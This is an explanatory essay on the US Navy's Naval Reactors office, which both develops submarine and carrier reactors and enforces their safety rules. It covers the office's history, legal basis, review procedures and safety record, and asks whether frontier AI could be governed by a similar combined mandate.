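# Naval Reactors: how one US Navy office both builds nuclear reactors and polices their safety, and whether frontier AI could be governed the same way

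## What Naval Reactors is and why its double role is a puzzle

Naval Reactors is the US government office in charge of the nuclear reactors that power Navy submarines and aircraft carriers. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and a single admiral directs it for both. Its engineers develop the reactor designs, direct the laboratories and manufacturers that turn those designs into hardware, and remain responsible for each plant until the Navy scraps the ship. The same office writes the safety rules for the reactors and checks that shipyards, suppliers and crews follow them, using powers that Congress has written into law. The office, also called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, reported 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024 and more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

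Governments usually separate the job of developing a technology from the job of setting and enforcing its safety rules. A body that does both holds a combined mandate. A separate regulator enforces the rules and has no part in developing, buying or promoting what it regulates. The United States created one for civilian nuclear power in January 1975. Until then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had both promoted nuclear power and licensed it, and Congress split the agency in good part because of that conflict. Naval Reactors was a division of the AEC at the time, and Congress moved it intact, with both its development and safety roles. It went on to build up its long record without a reactor accident under the arrangement Congress had just rejected for civilian power.

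### What a naval reactor does

A reactor produces heat. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, or fission, into two lighter nuclei called fission products. This releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. The reactor's core holds the uranium fuel and sustains this chain reaction. Most fission products are intensely radioactive, and reactor safety largely means keeping them inside the fuel.

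Every American nuclear warship now in service uses a pressurized-water reactor. Pumps drive water, the coolant, through the core and around a sealed loop called the primary system, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. In the steam generators, heat from this water passes through a metal boundary into the secondary system, a separate loop at lower pressure. The water there boils, and the steam spins turbines that turn the propeller and make electricity. Because the two loops never mix, radioactive material in the primary water stays out of the turbines, and shielding around the reactor protects the crew. None of this needs air, whereas a diesel submarine had to surface, or come close enough to use a snorkel, whenever it ran its engines, and its batteries lasted only hours.

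Operators control the chain reaction with rods of a material that absorbs neutrons. Pulling the rods out lets the reaction grow, and pushing them in slows it. In an emergency, the crew or an automatic system drives all the rods in at once, called a scram, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. The core still produces heat afterwards because the fission products go on decaying, and operators cannot stop that decay. The heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of the previous power in the first moments, and still around half a per cent a day later. A core that had been producing 100 megawatts of heat would put out 6 or 7 megawatts just after the scram.

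This leftover heat causes much of the danger. If a pipe breaks and the primary water escapes, or the water stops circulating, the fuel can overheat and its metal casing can fail. Fission products then get into the primary system and, if that leaks too, beyond it. The chain reaction can also damage the core if it produces heat faster than the water can carry it away, for example because someone has withdrawn the rods too far. On a ship, the plant has to survive battle shock and frequent, rapid changes of power, and the crew lives a short walk from the core. A scram can itself endanger a submerged crew, which relies on the reactor for propulsion, air and water, so whoever sets a submarine's safety rules has to weigh the danger of stopping the reactor as well as the danger of running it.

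### From Oak Ridge to the *Nautilus*

In June 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman G. Rickover, who had run the electrical section of its Bureau of Ships during the war, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a wartime atomic bomb project site. Four younger officers and three civilian engineers and scientists from the bureau went with him. *Nuclear Navy 1946-1962* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), written by official AEC historians with open access to the programme's files, reports that many in the bureau did not want Rickover in the job. He insisted on settling technical questions himself instead of supervising contractors from a distance. As a concession to the objectors, his chief, Admiral Earle Mills, sent him without formal command of the group. Rickover got round this by persuading his Army superiors at Oak Ridge to let him write the younger officers' fitness reports, on which their promotion depended. He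 had the group attend every available course and write up what they learned in clear English. In November 1946 he estimated that a shipboard plant would take five to eight years.

The Navy could not build the plant alone, because Congress had just created the AEC as a civilian agency with a near-monopoly on atomic technology. Through most of 1948 the two sides argued over how to proceed. The AEC's scientists wanted to study several kinds of reactor before anyone committed to an engine, but Rickover and Mills wanted an industrial contractor to start work on a submarine reactor at once. On 4 August Mills created a nuclear power branch in the Bureau of Ships, Code 390, with Rickover at its head. In December the AEC signed a contract with Westinghouse for a submarine plant "within the shortest practicable time". Early in 1949 the AEC took Rickover's group into its new reactor development division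 as the Naval Reactors Branch, so the same people now belonged to both the Navy and the AEC.

Rickover made good use of this arrangement. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he could write a letter for his AEC superior asking the Navy to act, then draft the Navy's approval for Mills to sign, although collecting the signatures might still take weeks of persuasion. Nobody designed Naval Reactors as a model of regulation. Its structure came out of two years of bargaining, and they judge that none of the leaders of 1949 would have chosen anything so tangled. The builders became responsible for safety partly because hardly anyone else understood the reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration, or ERDA (1976), which inherited the office in the 1970s, recalled that Naval Reactors and its laboratories had held most of the expertise in reactor safety and had to set criteria without precedents.

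Rickover's group tested the design on land before using it at sea. A full-size submarine plant started up at a test site in Idaho in 1953, and the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, put to sea on 17 January 1955, a little over eight years after Rickover's estimate. A second submarine, the *Seawolf*, used liquid metal as its coolant from 1957. It ran successfully until its first refuelling, but the Navy concluded that pressurized water suited ships better and has based every later design on it. *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026) largely credits Rickover with all of this and with civilian nuclear power. Hewlett and Duncan give more credit to Mills, who took the political risk of appointing him, and to the officials who brokered the compromise of 1948.

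### The case against letting the builder police itself

The objection to having one agency both build reactors and regulate their safety is that its incentives weaken oversight, even if nobody is careless or corrupt. The people it answers to judge it by how many reactors it delivers. Everyone can see the time and money spent on a safety requirement, but not the accident it prevents. The agency's officials come up through the same laboratories as the engineers they judge and share their belief in the technology, so a builder's reassurance persuades them more easily than it would an outsider. They also have a motive to keep quiet about any faults they find, since publishing them helps the programme's opponents.

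The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the standard example of the conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs, which were to continue making weapons, promote commercial reactors, and protect the public from their hazards. Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) concludes that these jobs proved incompatible in one agency. Walker and Wellock write as historians of the separate regulator that replaced the AEC, so they have some stake in that conclusion, but they cite specific decisions. Willard Libby, one of the AEC's commissioners, worried in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted reactors sooner, and repeatedly threatened to make the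 AEC build them itself if private firms were slow.

In 1956 this pressure affected a decision on a reactor permit. In January a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a far less familiar type than the water-cooled ones, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that it lacked the information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In June, with the application still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's doubts. The AEC then offered the panel's report to its oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused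 to give it to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to grant a construction permit marked "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they would ordinarily satisfy themselves on safety before issuing a permit, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

The AEC did consider safety. Its regulatory staff had reviewed the plans and recommended the permit because the company agreed to run tests that would answer the panel's questions, and the company still needed a further licence before it could operate the reactor. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC did not rank industrial growth above safety, though it did treat growth as the more immediate need. The project went ahead, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, without a significant release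 of radioactive material to the public.

Right after the permit was issued, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional oversight committee, had his staff study whether different agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit into an agency that only regulated. This is a serious argument for combining the two roles in any young technology whose builders employ most of the people who understand it. Anderson pursued openness instead. His amendments to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provided government insurance against reactor accidents, established the expert panel in law, made its licensing reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

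### What Congress divided and what it left whole

The AEC's two roles were separated eighteen years after the Detroit permit. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of civilian nuclear power as its only job. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research, development and weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Some 6,300 of the AEC's staff went to ERDA and just under 2,000 to the NRC. In its own chronology, the NRC links its creation to the view that promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety was a conflict of interest.

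Naval Reactors went to ERDA, the development agency. The reasoning behind the NRC might have suggested taking away the office's safety work, but the arguments ERDA collected in its 1976 report are about whether the office belonged in the energy agency or the Pentagon. A House committee doubted that the office would have achieved most of what it had outside the AEC. Senator Henry Jackson credited its success to Rickover's independence, and thought a transfer to the Pentagon would be the worst thing that could happen to it. ERDA's main reason for leaving the office where it was was that the arrangement had worked for more than 25 years. That judgement should carry less weight because Naval Reactors was one of the staff divisions under ERDA's head of nuclear energy that wrote the analysis.

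Naval Reactors had some outside oversight. According to ERDA, the NRC and the expert panel on reactor safeguards reviewed each new naval design, and the Navy obtained the NRC's agreement before operating the reactor. Naval Reactors kept responsibility for day-to-day inspection and enforcement.

The AEC's civilian side and Naval Reactors had much in common, which makes the difference between them harder to explain. Rickover's office designed the reactor for Shippingport, the first large American nuclear power station, and the pressurized-water type went on to dominate the civilian industry. People moved between the two as well, including Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who directed the AEC's civilian reactor development. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, published in Physics Today, a former Los Alamos employee blames Shaw for strategic mistakes with lasting consequences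 for safety. If this one critic is right, Rickover's training did not reproduce his results in another agency with a combined mandate. Separating regulation from development has not ended the argument either. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, from its response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to President Trump's Executive Order 14300.

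This history raises two questions. The first is what explains the Naval Reactors record, when Congress found the same combination of roles unworkable on the civilian side of the same agency. The second is whether a government could use a combined mandate for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The builders of those models also employ many of the people best able to judge the risks. The answer to the second question depends on the answer to the first. If the record is largely due to the combined mandate itself, there is a case for copying that mandate. If it is due more to things the Navy had and the AEC lacked, a government that copied only the mandate could repeat the AEC's problems.

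## How one office both builds reactors and enforces their safety

Naval Reactors employs few of the people who build or run its reactors, but it has authority over all their work. Contractors operate the laboratories that design the plants, shipyards install them, and sailors run them at sea. The office's engineers set the technical requirements and grant or refuse departures from them, a power known as technical authority. They also check by inspection, audit and test that everyone has met the requirements, which is called compliance verification. Naval Reactors holds both powers over the reactor, whereas the Navy splits them between different offices for protecting submarines against flooding.

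Much of the public detail comes from a benchmarking report by NASA (2003), which studied the office for safety lessons in the months before and after losing the space shuttle *Columbia*. The table shows who does what, based on that report and the office's own 2025 description.

| Stage | Who does the work | What Naval Reactors decides and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Two government-owned laboratories, Bettis and Knolls | Sets the requirements and approves the final design |
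| Buying components | A procurement contractor and 30 to 35 critical suppliers | Sets the specifications and directs the Defense Department inspectors at suppliers' plants |
| Construction, overhaul and refuelling | Two private and four Navy shipyards | Approves test procedures, watches the work and can stop it |
| First start-up and sea trials | Shipyard, laboratory and crew | Examines the crew, authorises the start-up and supervises the trials |
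| Operation | Navy crews under fleet commanders | Sets the standards for qualifying and examining operators, and reviews reported faults |
| Disposal | Shipyards and a fuel facility in Idaho | Sets the rules for defuelling, shipping and disposing of the plant |

### The law

Until 1982 the arrangement depended heavily on Rickover, who had run the office for more than 33 years. He retired on 31 January, and the next day President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the structure and practices Rickover had built. The order, which the U.S. Code reprints in full, keeps one director for both departments and lists the director's duties in each separately. Both lists run from research, design and procurement to maintenance and "ultimate disposition", and both include "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" for reactor safety and radiation. Those standards protect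 the public and the environment as well as the crew.

In 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until changed by law, so a later president cannot withdraw it on their own. In December 2025 Congress repealed this provision, previously cited as 50 U.S.C. 2511, and re-enacted the same rule as 10 U.S.C. 6102 (*Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). A companion section from 1999, 50 U.S.C. 2406, covers the director's place in the Department of Energy.

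The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. A civilian may hold the post, but every director since Rickover has been a four-star admiral, and the order requires the Navy to nominate any officer appointed as director for that rank. The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can shorten or extend the term only if both agree, so a director who angers one of them by delaying a ship has some protection. According to the *History of Naval Reactors*, published by a private historical association, three of the six directors between Rickover and the present one served eight years, and the others served about three, six and nine.

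In the Navy, the director of Naval Reactors reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer, and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. In the Department of Energy, the director is a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also looks after nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* section requires the director to report to the Secretary of Energy through that agency's administrator but also allows direct access to the Secretary. The administrator has little control over the director's work, because the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* section gives the administrator authority over the agency's programmes except the functions that the order assigns to Naval Reactors.

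The director's Energy Department post matters for regulation as well as for money and laboratories. *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (Bowman, 2000), testimony by the director at the time, quotes Admiral Henry Chiles's advice to the Senate that the office must stay outside the Defense Department so that it could keep regulating. If the director held only a Navy post, the Navy's leaders could treat reactor safety rules as Navy policy and change them. The Energy post gives the director authority that the Navy cannot take away. Both men came from the programme and wanted to keep its powers, but this reasoning does not depend on their motives.

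### A small headquarters

Naval Reactors had about 380 people at headquarters in 2003, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices at the laboratories, shipyards and contractors, according to NASA. This staff directs a much larger workforce. The two laboratories then employed about 5,500 people, and nearly 8,000 according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 description. The six shipyards have about 70,000 employees, though many of them do no nuclear work. The office oversaw 103 reactors in 2003, slightly more than it does now.

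Headquarters has only four levels: the director, the section heads, the group heads and the engineers responsible for particular systems or parts. In 2003, 25 section heads reported to the director, who had about 40 direct reports counting the heads of field offices and contractors, far more than management textbooks usually recommend. Some sections handle a type of equipment, such as valves or the reactor core, and others a discipline, such as materials. Project officers are responsible for particular ships. These responsibilities overlap on purpose, so that several people with different concerns examine the same problem. Every manager has technical training, including the head of public communications.

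The laboratories have little financial reason to hurry, because their contracts repay their costs and add a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early or cheaply. The two laboratories also check each other. One leads the design of a new plant, and the other designs some of the components and reviews the rest. In 2003 subsidiaries of two companies, Bechtel and Lockheed Martin, ran the laboratories, but one contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, now runs both. Engineers at the second laboratory can still find mistakes, but they no longer work for a rival firm, so the check may be weaker than the one NASA described.

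### One fault, step by step

Suppose a valve in a submarine's primary system starts to stick. The crew must report any departure from normal operation and propose how to prevent a repeat. Engineers at headquarters review the report, the director gets a copy, and other parts of the programme receive it in case they have the same valve.

The laboratory responsible for the design then recommends a repair. It must reach its own view without first asking headquarters what answer would be acceptable. The recommendation must include any disagreement inside the laboratory and the reasons for not following it. If the disagreement concerns reactor safety, the author must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.

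At headquarters, the recommendation goes to the engineer in the component section who is responsible for that valve. This engineer asks the other interested sections for comments, consults more experienced colleagues, decides whether to approve the repair, and writes the reply. The engineer then sends the reply around headquarters with two lists, one of people who must agree to it and one of people who only need to know. Staff call this step "tissuing", after the thin paper once used for copies. People on the second list can ask to move to the first, or suggest someone the engineer has forgotten.

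Every responsible section must agree before a decision goes out, a rule called concurrence. For the valve, the fluid systems section would consider how the repair affects the rest of the cooling system. The project officer would consider the ship and make sure the right sections were involved. The materials section might examine the metal. The reactor safety staff would either concur or receive a copy, depending on the issue. Each reviewer must judge both whether the repair is sound in their own discipline and whether it is a good idea overall, so an electrical engineer who thinks the mechanical repair is unwise is expected to object.

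The director gets a pink copy of the letter at the same time as the other copies go out. If the director has a question, the letter waits until the author and the section head have answered it. Engineers who disagree first try to settle it themselves, then take it to their section heads. If that fails, the objectors write a dissent, and the director either asks for more analysis or decides. An author who changes the letter substantially must go back to everyone who has already agreed, or send the letter round again with a new pink copy.

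The decision goes out as a formal letter, because nobody may authorise technical work by email. If the repair changes how sailors use the equipment, a section that includes recent operators must also agree, and a ship may try out the new procedure first. The shipyard or laboratory that receives the letter is still expected to object if it sees a technical problem. Urgent faults follow a faster route but still need a written record and the same reviews. In 2003, engineers spent about 36 hours on a doubtful circuit before restricting how crews could operate the plant, and then developed a permanent repair.

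The shipyard repairs the valve by following a written procedure with inspections at set points, then tests it before returning it to service. A field representative, an engineer or officer whom headquarters has stationed at the yard, can watch any of this work unannounced on any of the three daily shifts. Headquarters tracks the correction until it has evidence that the repair worked.

NASA's account of this process is good evidence of how the office intends to make decisions, but weaker evidence of how engineers behave when a ship is late and the director is impatient. NASA's team met the office on only five days between October 2002 and June 2003, and the office's own head of reactor safety signed the report to confirm that its description was accurate.

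### Letters and field representatives

The director gets information independently of the section heads. The heads of the field offices and contractors speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. Field office heads, their technical assistants and the contractors' general managers also write to the director every two weeks, and many of the managers below them write every four weeks. Commanding officers write monthly while their ship is in maintenance and quarterly while it is operating. If a shipyard manager plays down a problem, the director may still learn of it from the field representative's letter or the captain's.

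The letters let a junior manager's worry reach the director without several layers of editing. Letter writers must discuss the contents with the responsible engineers at headquarters, so they cannot use the letters to complain behind a colleague's back. Because all of the letters go to the director, they would do less good if the director were the one who had misjudged a problem.

The office sorts problems into incidents, near misses and minor deficiencies, on the theory that correcting many small faults prevents a few large ones. After an incident, the commanding officer or head of the facility must write directly to the director. A near miss usually leads to a formal management review, and headquarters takes part in some of these.

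Field offices check whether the paperwork matches the work. In 2003 each laboratory had about 70 field representatives, and each shipyard had between 6 and 20. Experienced people from headquarters lead these offices, and many later return to top jobs there. At the laboratories, a manager has a week to answer a deficiency report, and after a formal audit the field office must approve the planned correction. The field offices formally audited the laboratories 919 times over one three-year period, according to a count NASA took from Congress's auditors.

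Field representatives at shipyards and training reactors can stop unsafe work immediately. If a representative orders a training reactor shut down over a safety problem, the operators need the director's agreement to restart it. The sites themselves order most stoppages, because their managers would rather act before the representative does.

Headquarters also sends about 20 senior people to each shipyard and training site every two years for a broad evaluation. Before the visit, the site lists its own weaknesses and the field office comments on the list. The visitors then mark the site down for problems missing from the list. The people who wrote the requirements take part in the audits, whereas in many organisations an auditor works through a checklist that someone else has written. These specialists are harder to fool and can see when a rule does not work in practice, but they may find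 it harder to see that a rule they wrote is wrong.

Control is tightest before a new reactor first starts up. A joint group from the shipyard, the field office, the crew and the laboratory approves the tests, and its decisions must be unanimous. A headquarters team examines the crew. The director can authorise the start of the chain reaction only after these steps, and also supervises the first sea trials.

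### Safety without a veto

Naval Reactors has a Reactor Safety and Analysis section. Its staff prepare the safety analyses for new designs, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews, and advise on other decisions. Its head manages no equipment and so has less reason than other section heads to trade safety against cost. But the section's views carry the same weight as any other section's. It has no special veto, and its disputes go to the director like everyone else's.

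The office calls this approach "embedded" or "mainstreamed" safety. No single document lists its safety criteria, because they are spread through the specifications for each part and procedure. The engineer who makes a decision remains responsible for its safety, even after others have reviewed it.

The main argument for this approach is that it keeps engineers responsible for safety. If a separate department has to approve every decision, engineers may start to treat safety as that department's problem and aim only to get its approval. Rickover thought nobody was really responsible unless you could name the person to blame when something went wrong. Bowman likewise credited the office's success partly to clear, central accountability (*2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). Embedding safety staff also involves them while a design can still change, rather than after it is finished.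 NASA noted that people further from a programme usually know less about it, so a more independent reviewer may be less useful.

The argument against combining the two roles is that the same person weighs safety against the programme's other goals. The office's first land-based submarine reactor had so many automatic safety interlocks that it kept shutting down, and Rickover had some of them disabled. The reactor then ran well, and a submarine needs a reactor that keeps running. But no outsider had to agree that he had disabled the right ones. Under the same rules, a less careful director could make a bad decision without outside approval.

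NASA's loss of two Space Shuttle crews makes this objection more serious. NASA's report concluded that Naval Reactors was organised more like the Shuttle programme than like the Navy's flooding-safety programme, because Naval Reactors and the Shuttle programme both settled most disputes within their own chain of command. NASA called Naval Reactors "world-class" but did not propose to copy embedded safety. Instead, it suggested strengthening its own independent engineering and safety organisations, and pointed to the flooding-safety programme as a possible model for checking compliance.

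The two programmes differed in who made the first decision. In the Shuttle programme, a manager who also answered for cost and schedule decided technical disputes. Engineering and safety directors could advise or appeal, but they had no veto. At Naval Reactors, the lead technical section decides with the others, and the project officer is one voice among them. The Shuttle programme also set some requirements that it expected to miss, and its managers signed waivers when it missed them. Naval Reactors tries to set requirements that people can meet, and then enforces them. These differences suggest that the lack of a safety veto matters less when engineers make the decisions and exceptions are rare, but they do not show that a veto would have harmed Naval Reactors.

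### What the office does not run

Naval Reactors develops and regulates reactors, but it does not run the Navy's shipbuilding programme or its fleet. It is formally a section of Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains ships. In 2003, other officials in and around that command managed the purchase of new submarines and the overhaul of old ones, and fleet commanders decided where the ships went. Naval Reactors manages the reactor part of each project itself, so that a shipbuilding manager who is short of time or money cannot cut reactor work to compensate.

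The office can overrule shipyards and fleet commanders on reactor matters. A yard cannot start a submarine's reactor without the director's permission, even if waiting would delay delivery. A ship's crew has to meet the director's standards, even when the fleet commander wants the ship at sea. A board of four to seven people examines each ship's crew every year, usually over two or three days, and reports to the ship's own commanders and to headquarters. The director does not command the crews, but has a say in choosing, training and assigning the people who run the reactors.

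Naval Reactors therefore acts much like a separate regulator towards a shipyard or a ship's captain. At a Navy shipyard, the people with the most to gain from an early start-up cannot approve it. The office's two roles overlap on the reactors themselves, where its engineers judge designs that the office has directed and paid for. The Atomic Energy Commission had a wider conflict of interest, as the Detroit permit showed.

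The separation has limits. The director is an admiral who must supply reactors that are both safe and effective in war, and who reports to the head of the service that uses them. In 2015 Admiral John Richardson left the office after three years to become Chief of Naval Operations, the head of that service. His move shows that the eight-year term cannot stop a director from hoping for promotion by the organisation whose ships the office polices, though it does not show that he was lenient with the fleet.

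The Navy is also reorganising Naval Sea Systems Command in 2026, moving about 70 per cent of its functions and staff to new acquisition executives to deliver ships faster. The *History of Naval Reactors* reports that the effect on Naval Reactors is not yet public. The order still protects the director's authority over reactors, but the new executives will have strong reasons to press for reactors to start up earlier.

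## What the record of no reactor accidents shows

The best evidence for Naval Reactors' way of working is its safety record. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program wrote in 2025 that in more than 7,600 reactor-years and over 177 million miles of travel through December 2024, "there has never been a reactor accident, nor any release of radioactivity" that harmed people's health or the environment. Brandon Williams, a former submarine officer who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, gave a newer figure of over 179 million miles in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (July 2026).

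The claim that naval reactors have never had an accident goes back to at least 1979, and its wording has changed since. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover told a House subcommittee two months after the Three Mile Island accident that there had never been an accident involving a naval reactor, or a release with a "significant" effect on the environment. The record then covered 1,800 reactor-years and 40 million miles. By the mid-2000s the totals had reached 5,700 and 134 million, according to the *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which the US government prepared for Japan. Williams wrote that no American vessel had suffered a reactor accident or a release "that has harmed human health or the environment". Read literally, his sentence allows for a harmless reactor accident and leaves out the reactors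 on land. This is probably loose drafting, since the office's own version has no such qualification.

The reactor-year total grew by about 1,900 in the roughly nineteen years after the fact sheet. That is about 100 a year, close to the number of reactors the Navy had, so the office must count each reactor in service for the whole year, including the months it is shut down in port. Mileage is a worse measure of risk because a reactor can overheat while its ship is tied up.

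### What counts as a reactor accident

The closest thing to a public definition of a reactor accident comes from the office's yearly report on radioactive waste, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*. In it, Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) write that radioactive material could escape from a core only if the fuel melted and the welded walls of the primary system also ruptured. On that reading, a reactor accident means damage to a core followed by an uncontrolled release of fission products. To reach the sea or the air, those products would also have to get through the reactor compartment and the ship's hull.

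Much can go wrong with a reactor before that point. The Federation of American Scientists' *Life of the Ship Reactors and Accelerated Testing* puts leaking fuel at the mild end. Fission products would contaminate the primary water, and the Navy might have to replace the fuel at great expense, but nobody outside the ship would be in danger. At the severe end, the pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, bursts, which could kill people and spread contamination beyond the ship. Under the strict definition, a crew could damage a core without ending the accident-free record, as long as the primary system held.

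The Navy says that even the mild failure does not happen. In the fact sheet, it told Japan that naval fuel, which is solid metal, never releases fission products into the coolant, whereas fuel in civilian reactors normally releases a little. Mueller and colleagues add that the coolant does contain traces of fission products, from uranium impurities in the metal around the fuel. These statements describe how the fuel is designed to behave, and outsiders cannot check them because the Navy does not publish its daily coolant measurements.

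An outside count gives a different picture because it covers more kinds of events. In *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, a study for a Nordic nuclear safety programme, Ølgaard (1996) collected 61 reported events on nuclear vessels, including fires, sinkings, serious seawater leaks and radiation exposures as well as reactor trouble. After he excluded the reports he did not believe, 35 Soviet or Russian events, five American and one French remained. He had no official access and warned that some of his information might be wrong. Even so, he knew of no Western nuclear vessel that had lost the cooling of its core, and no Western navy that seemed to have had a runaway chain reaction. His independent search for such accidents therefore supports the Navy's narrow claim, at least up to 1996.

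### Two reactors on the seabed

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, and neither loss counts as a reactor accident. The *Thresher* sank off New England in April 1963 with 129 men aboard, probably after flooding. Its reactor was shut down when the crew needed power to surface. The *Scorpion* sank south-west of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Shutting down a reactor protects its core even if it leaves the submarine without propulsion, so a loss like the *Thresher*'s doesn't appear in the record of reactor accidents.

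The wrecks have severely tested the Navy's fuel. The *Thresher* lies in about 8,500 feet of water and the *Scorpion* in more than 10,000. Survey teams sampled water, sediment and marine life near the *Thresher* soon after it sank and again in 1965, 1977, 1983, 1986 and 1998, and returned to the *Scorpion* in 1979, 1986 and 1998. According to Mueller and colleagues, none of the samples contained radioactivity from the fuel. The sediment did contain cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that forms when the reactor's cooling water carries specks of rust and worn metal past the core. The highest reading in 1998 was 2.02 picocuries per gram, less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. The *Scorpion* also carried two nuclear torpedoes, and the plutonium near it matched the background left by weapons tests.

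Mueller and colleagues expect the fuel to stay intact for centuries, because its metal casing corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year. Ølgaard was less sure about the rest of the core. He wrote that the chain reaction could start again if seawater corroded the control rods faster than the fuel. A slow restart would do little beyond warming the reactor, but rods that suddenly fell out could cause a surge of power. The Navy's samples cannot show whether this will happen, since they measure only what has leaked so far, and the latest survey in the 2026 report is 28 years old. The wrecks also provide no evidence about the more ordinary danger of a core overheating at power, because the sea that flooded them also cooled them.

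### Leaks, false records and cheating

The record also excludes less serious failures inside the programme. In April 1973 the submarine *Guardfish* leaked primary coolant while submerged in the Pacific. According to 1989 press reports, the crew surfaced, cleaned up and repaired the leak themselves, and four men went to hospital for monitoring. Ølgaard lists the case as an "incident". The reactor lost some coolant but did not lose the cooling that keeps its fuel from melting.

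In August 2008 the Navy told Japan that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water. It later dated the leak back to June 2006, and the ship had called at Japanese ports during that time. The Navy estimated that less than half a microcurie had leaked. By comparison, the whole fleet and its bases have released less than 2,000 microcuries of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore each year since 1971. But the US government had assured Japan in a fact sheet that its policy forbade any discharge of radioactive liquid that close to land, and the *Houston* broke that assurance for about two years before anyone noticed.

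The other two cases concern honesty. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped the daily chemical checks on the reactor's water for more than a month and had forged the log to hide it. The checks matter because impure water corrodes the fuel casing and the pipes. The Navy found no damage to the reactor and removed the captain. In 2014 it disclosed that sailors at its training reactors in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to an exam for instructors. Investigators implicated 78 people and concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy learned of it when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

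Neither case came close to damaging a core, but both bear on how much the record can prove. The Navy relies on several layers of protection, from the fuel itself to the inspectors, so one layer can fail for years without an accident. The cheating at Charleston went undetected for seven years despite the audits, letters and visits that are supposed to alert headquarters to trouble, and the accident record in 2013 would have shown no sign of it.

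Counting small failures over time would help, but the public figures can't be compared from one period to another. The office classes its more serious lapses in handling radioactive material as "radiological incidents". As performance improved, it kept widening the definition to include ever smaller faults, so that managers would go on finding things to correct. This is a sensible way to run a workplace, but Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026) concede in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* that it means nobody can judge the trend by counting incidents.

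On land, the record of contamination is mixed. When the Navy closed its shipyards at Charleston and Mare Island, California, in 1996, its workers found and removed only 2 or 3 microcuries of radioactivity from the programme at each, about as much as a household smoke detector contains. State officials and the Environmental Protection Agency checked independently and agreed with the results. The Knolls laboratory in New York has a worse record. The Atomic Energy Commission used a pilot plant there in the early 1950s to study how to extract plutonium, and left contaminated buildings and soil behind. In 2010 a contractor spread some of the contamination by demolishing one of the buildings in the open air. The plant had nothing to do with ship propulsion, and another part of the Energy Department ran the clean-up, so the contamination is weak evidence about Naval Reactors' own habits. It does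 show that a record without reactor accidents doesn't mean every site the office occupies is clean.

### Radiation doses to workers

The dose figures are more useful than the accident count because radiation exposure can be measured every year. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. In 1966, the worst year, shipyard workers and ships' crews together received about 22,300 rem. In 2025 they received 340 rem, although the Navy now has more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul. The 2025 average was 0.009 rem for each person monitored in the shipyards and 0.006 rem in the fleet. Both averages rose slightly from 2024, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to more overhaul work. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) covers the office's laboratories and land-based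 reactors.

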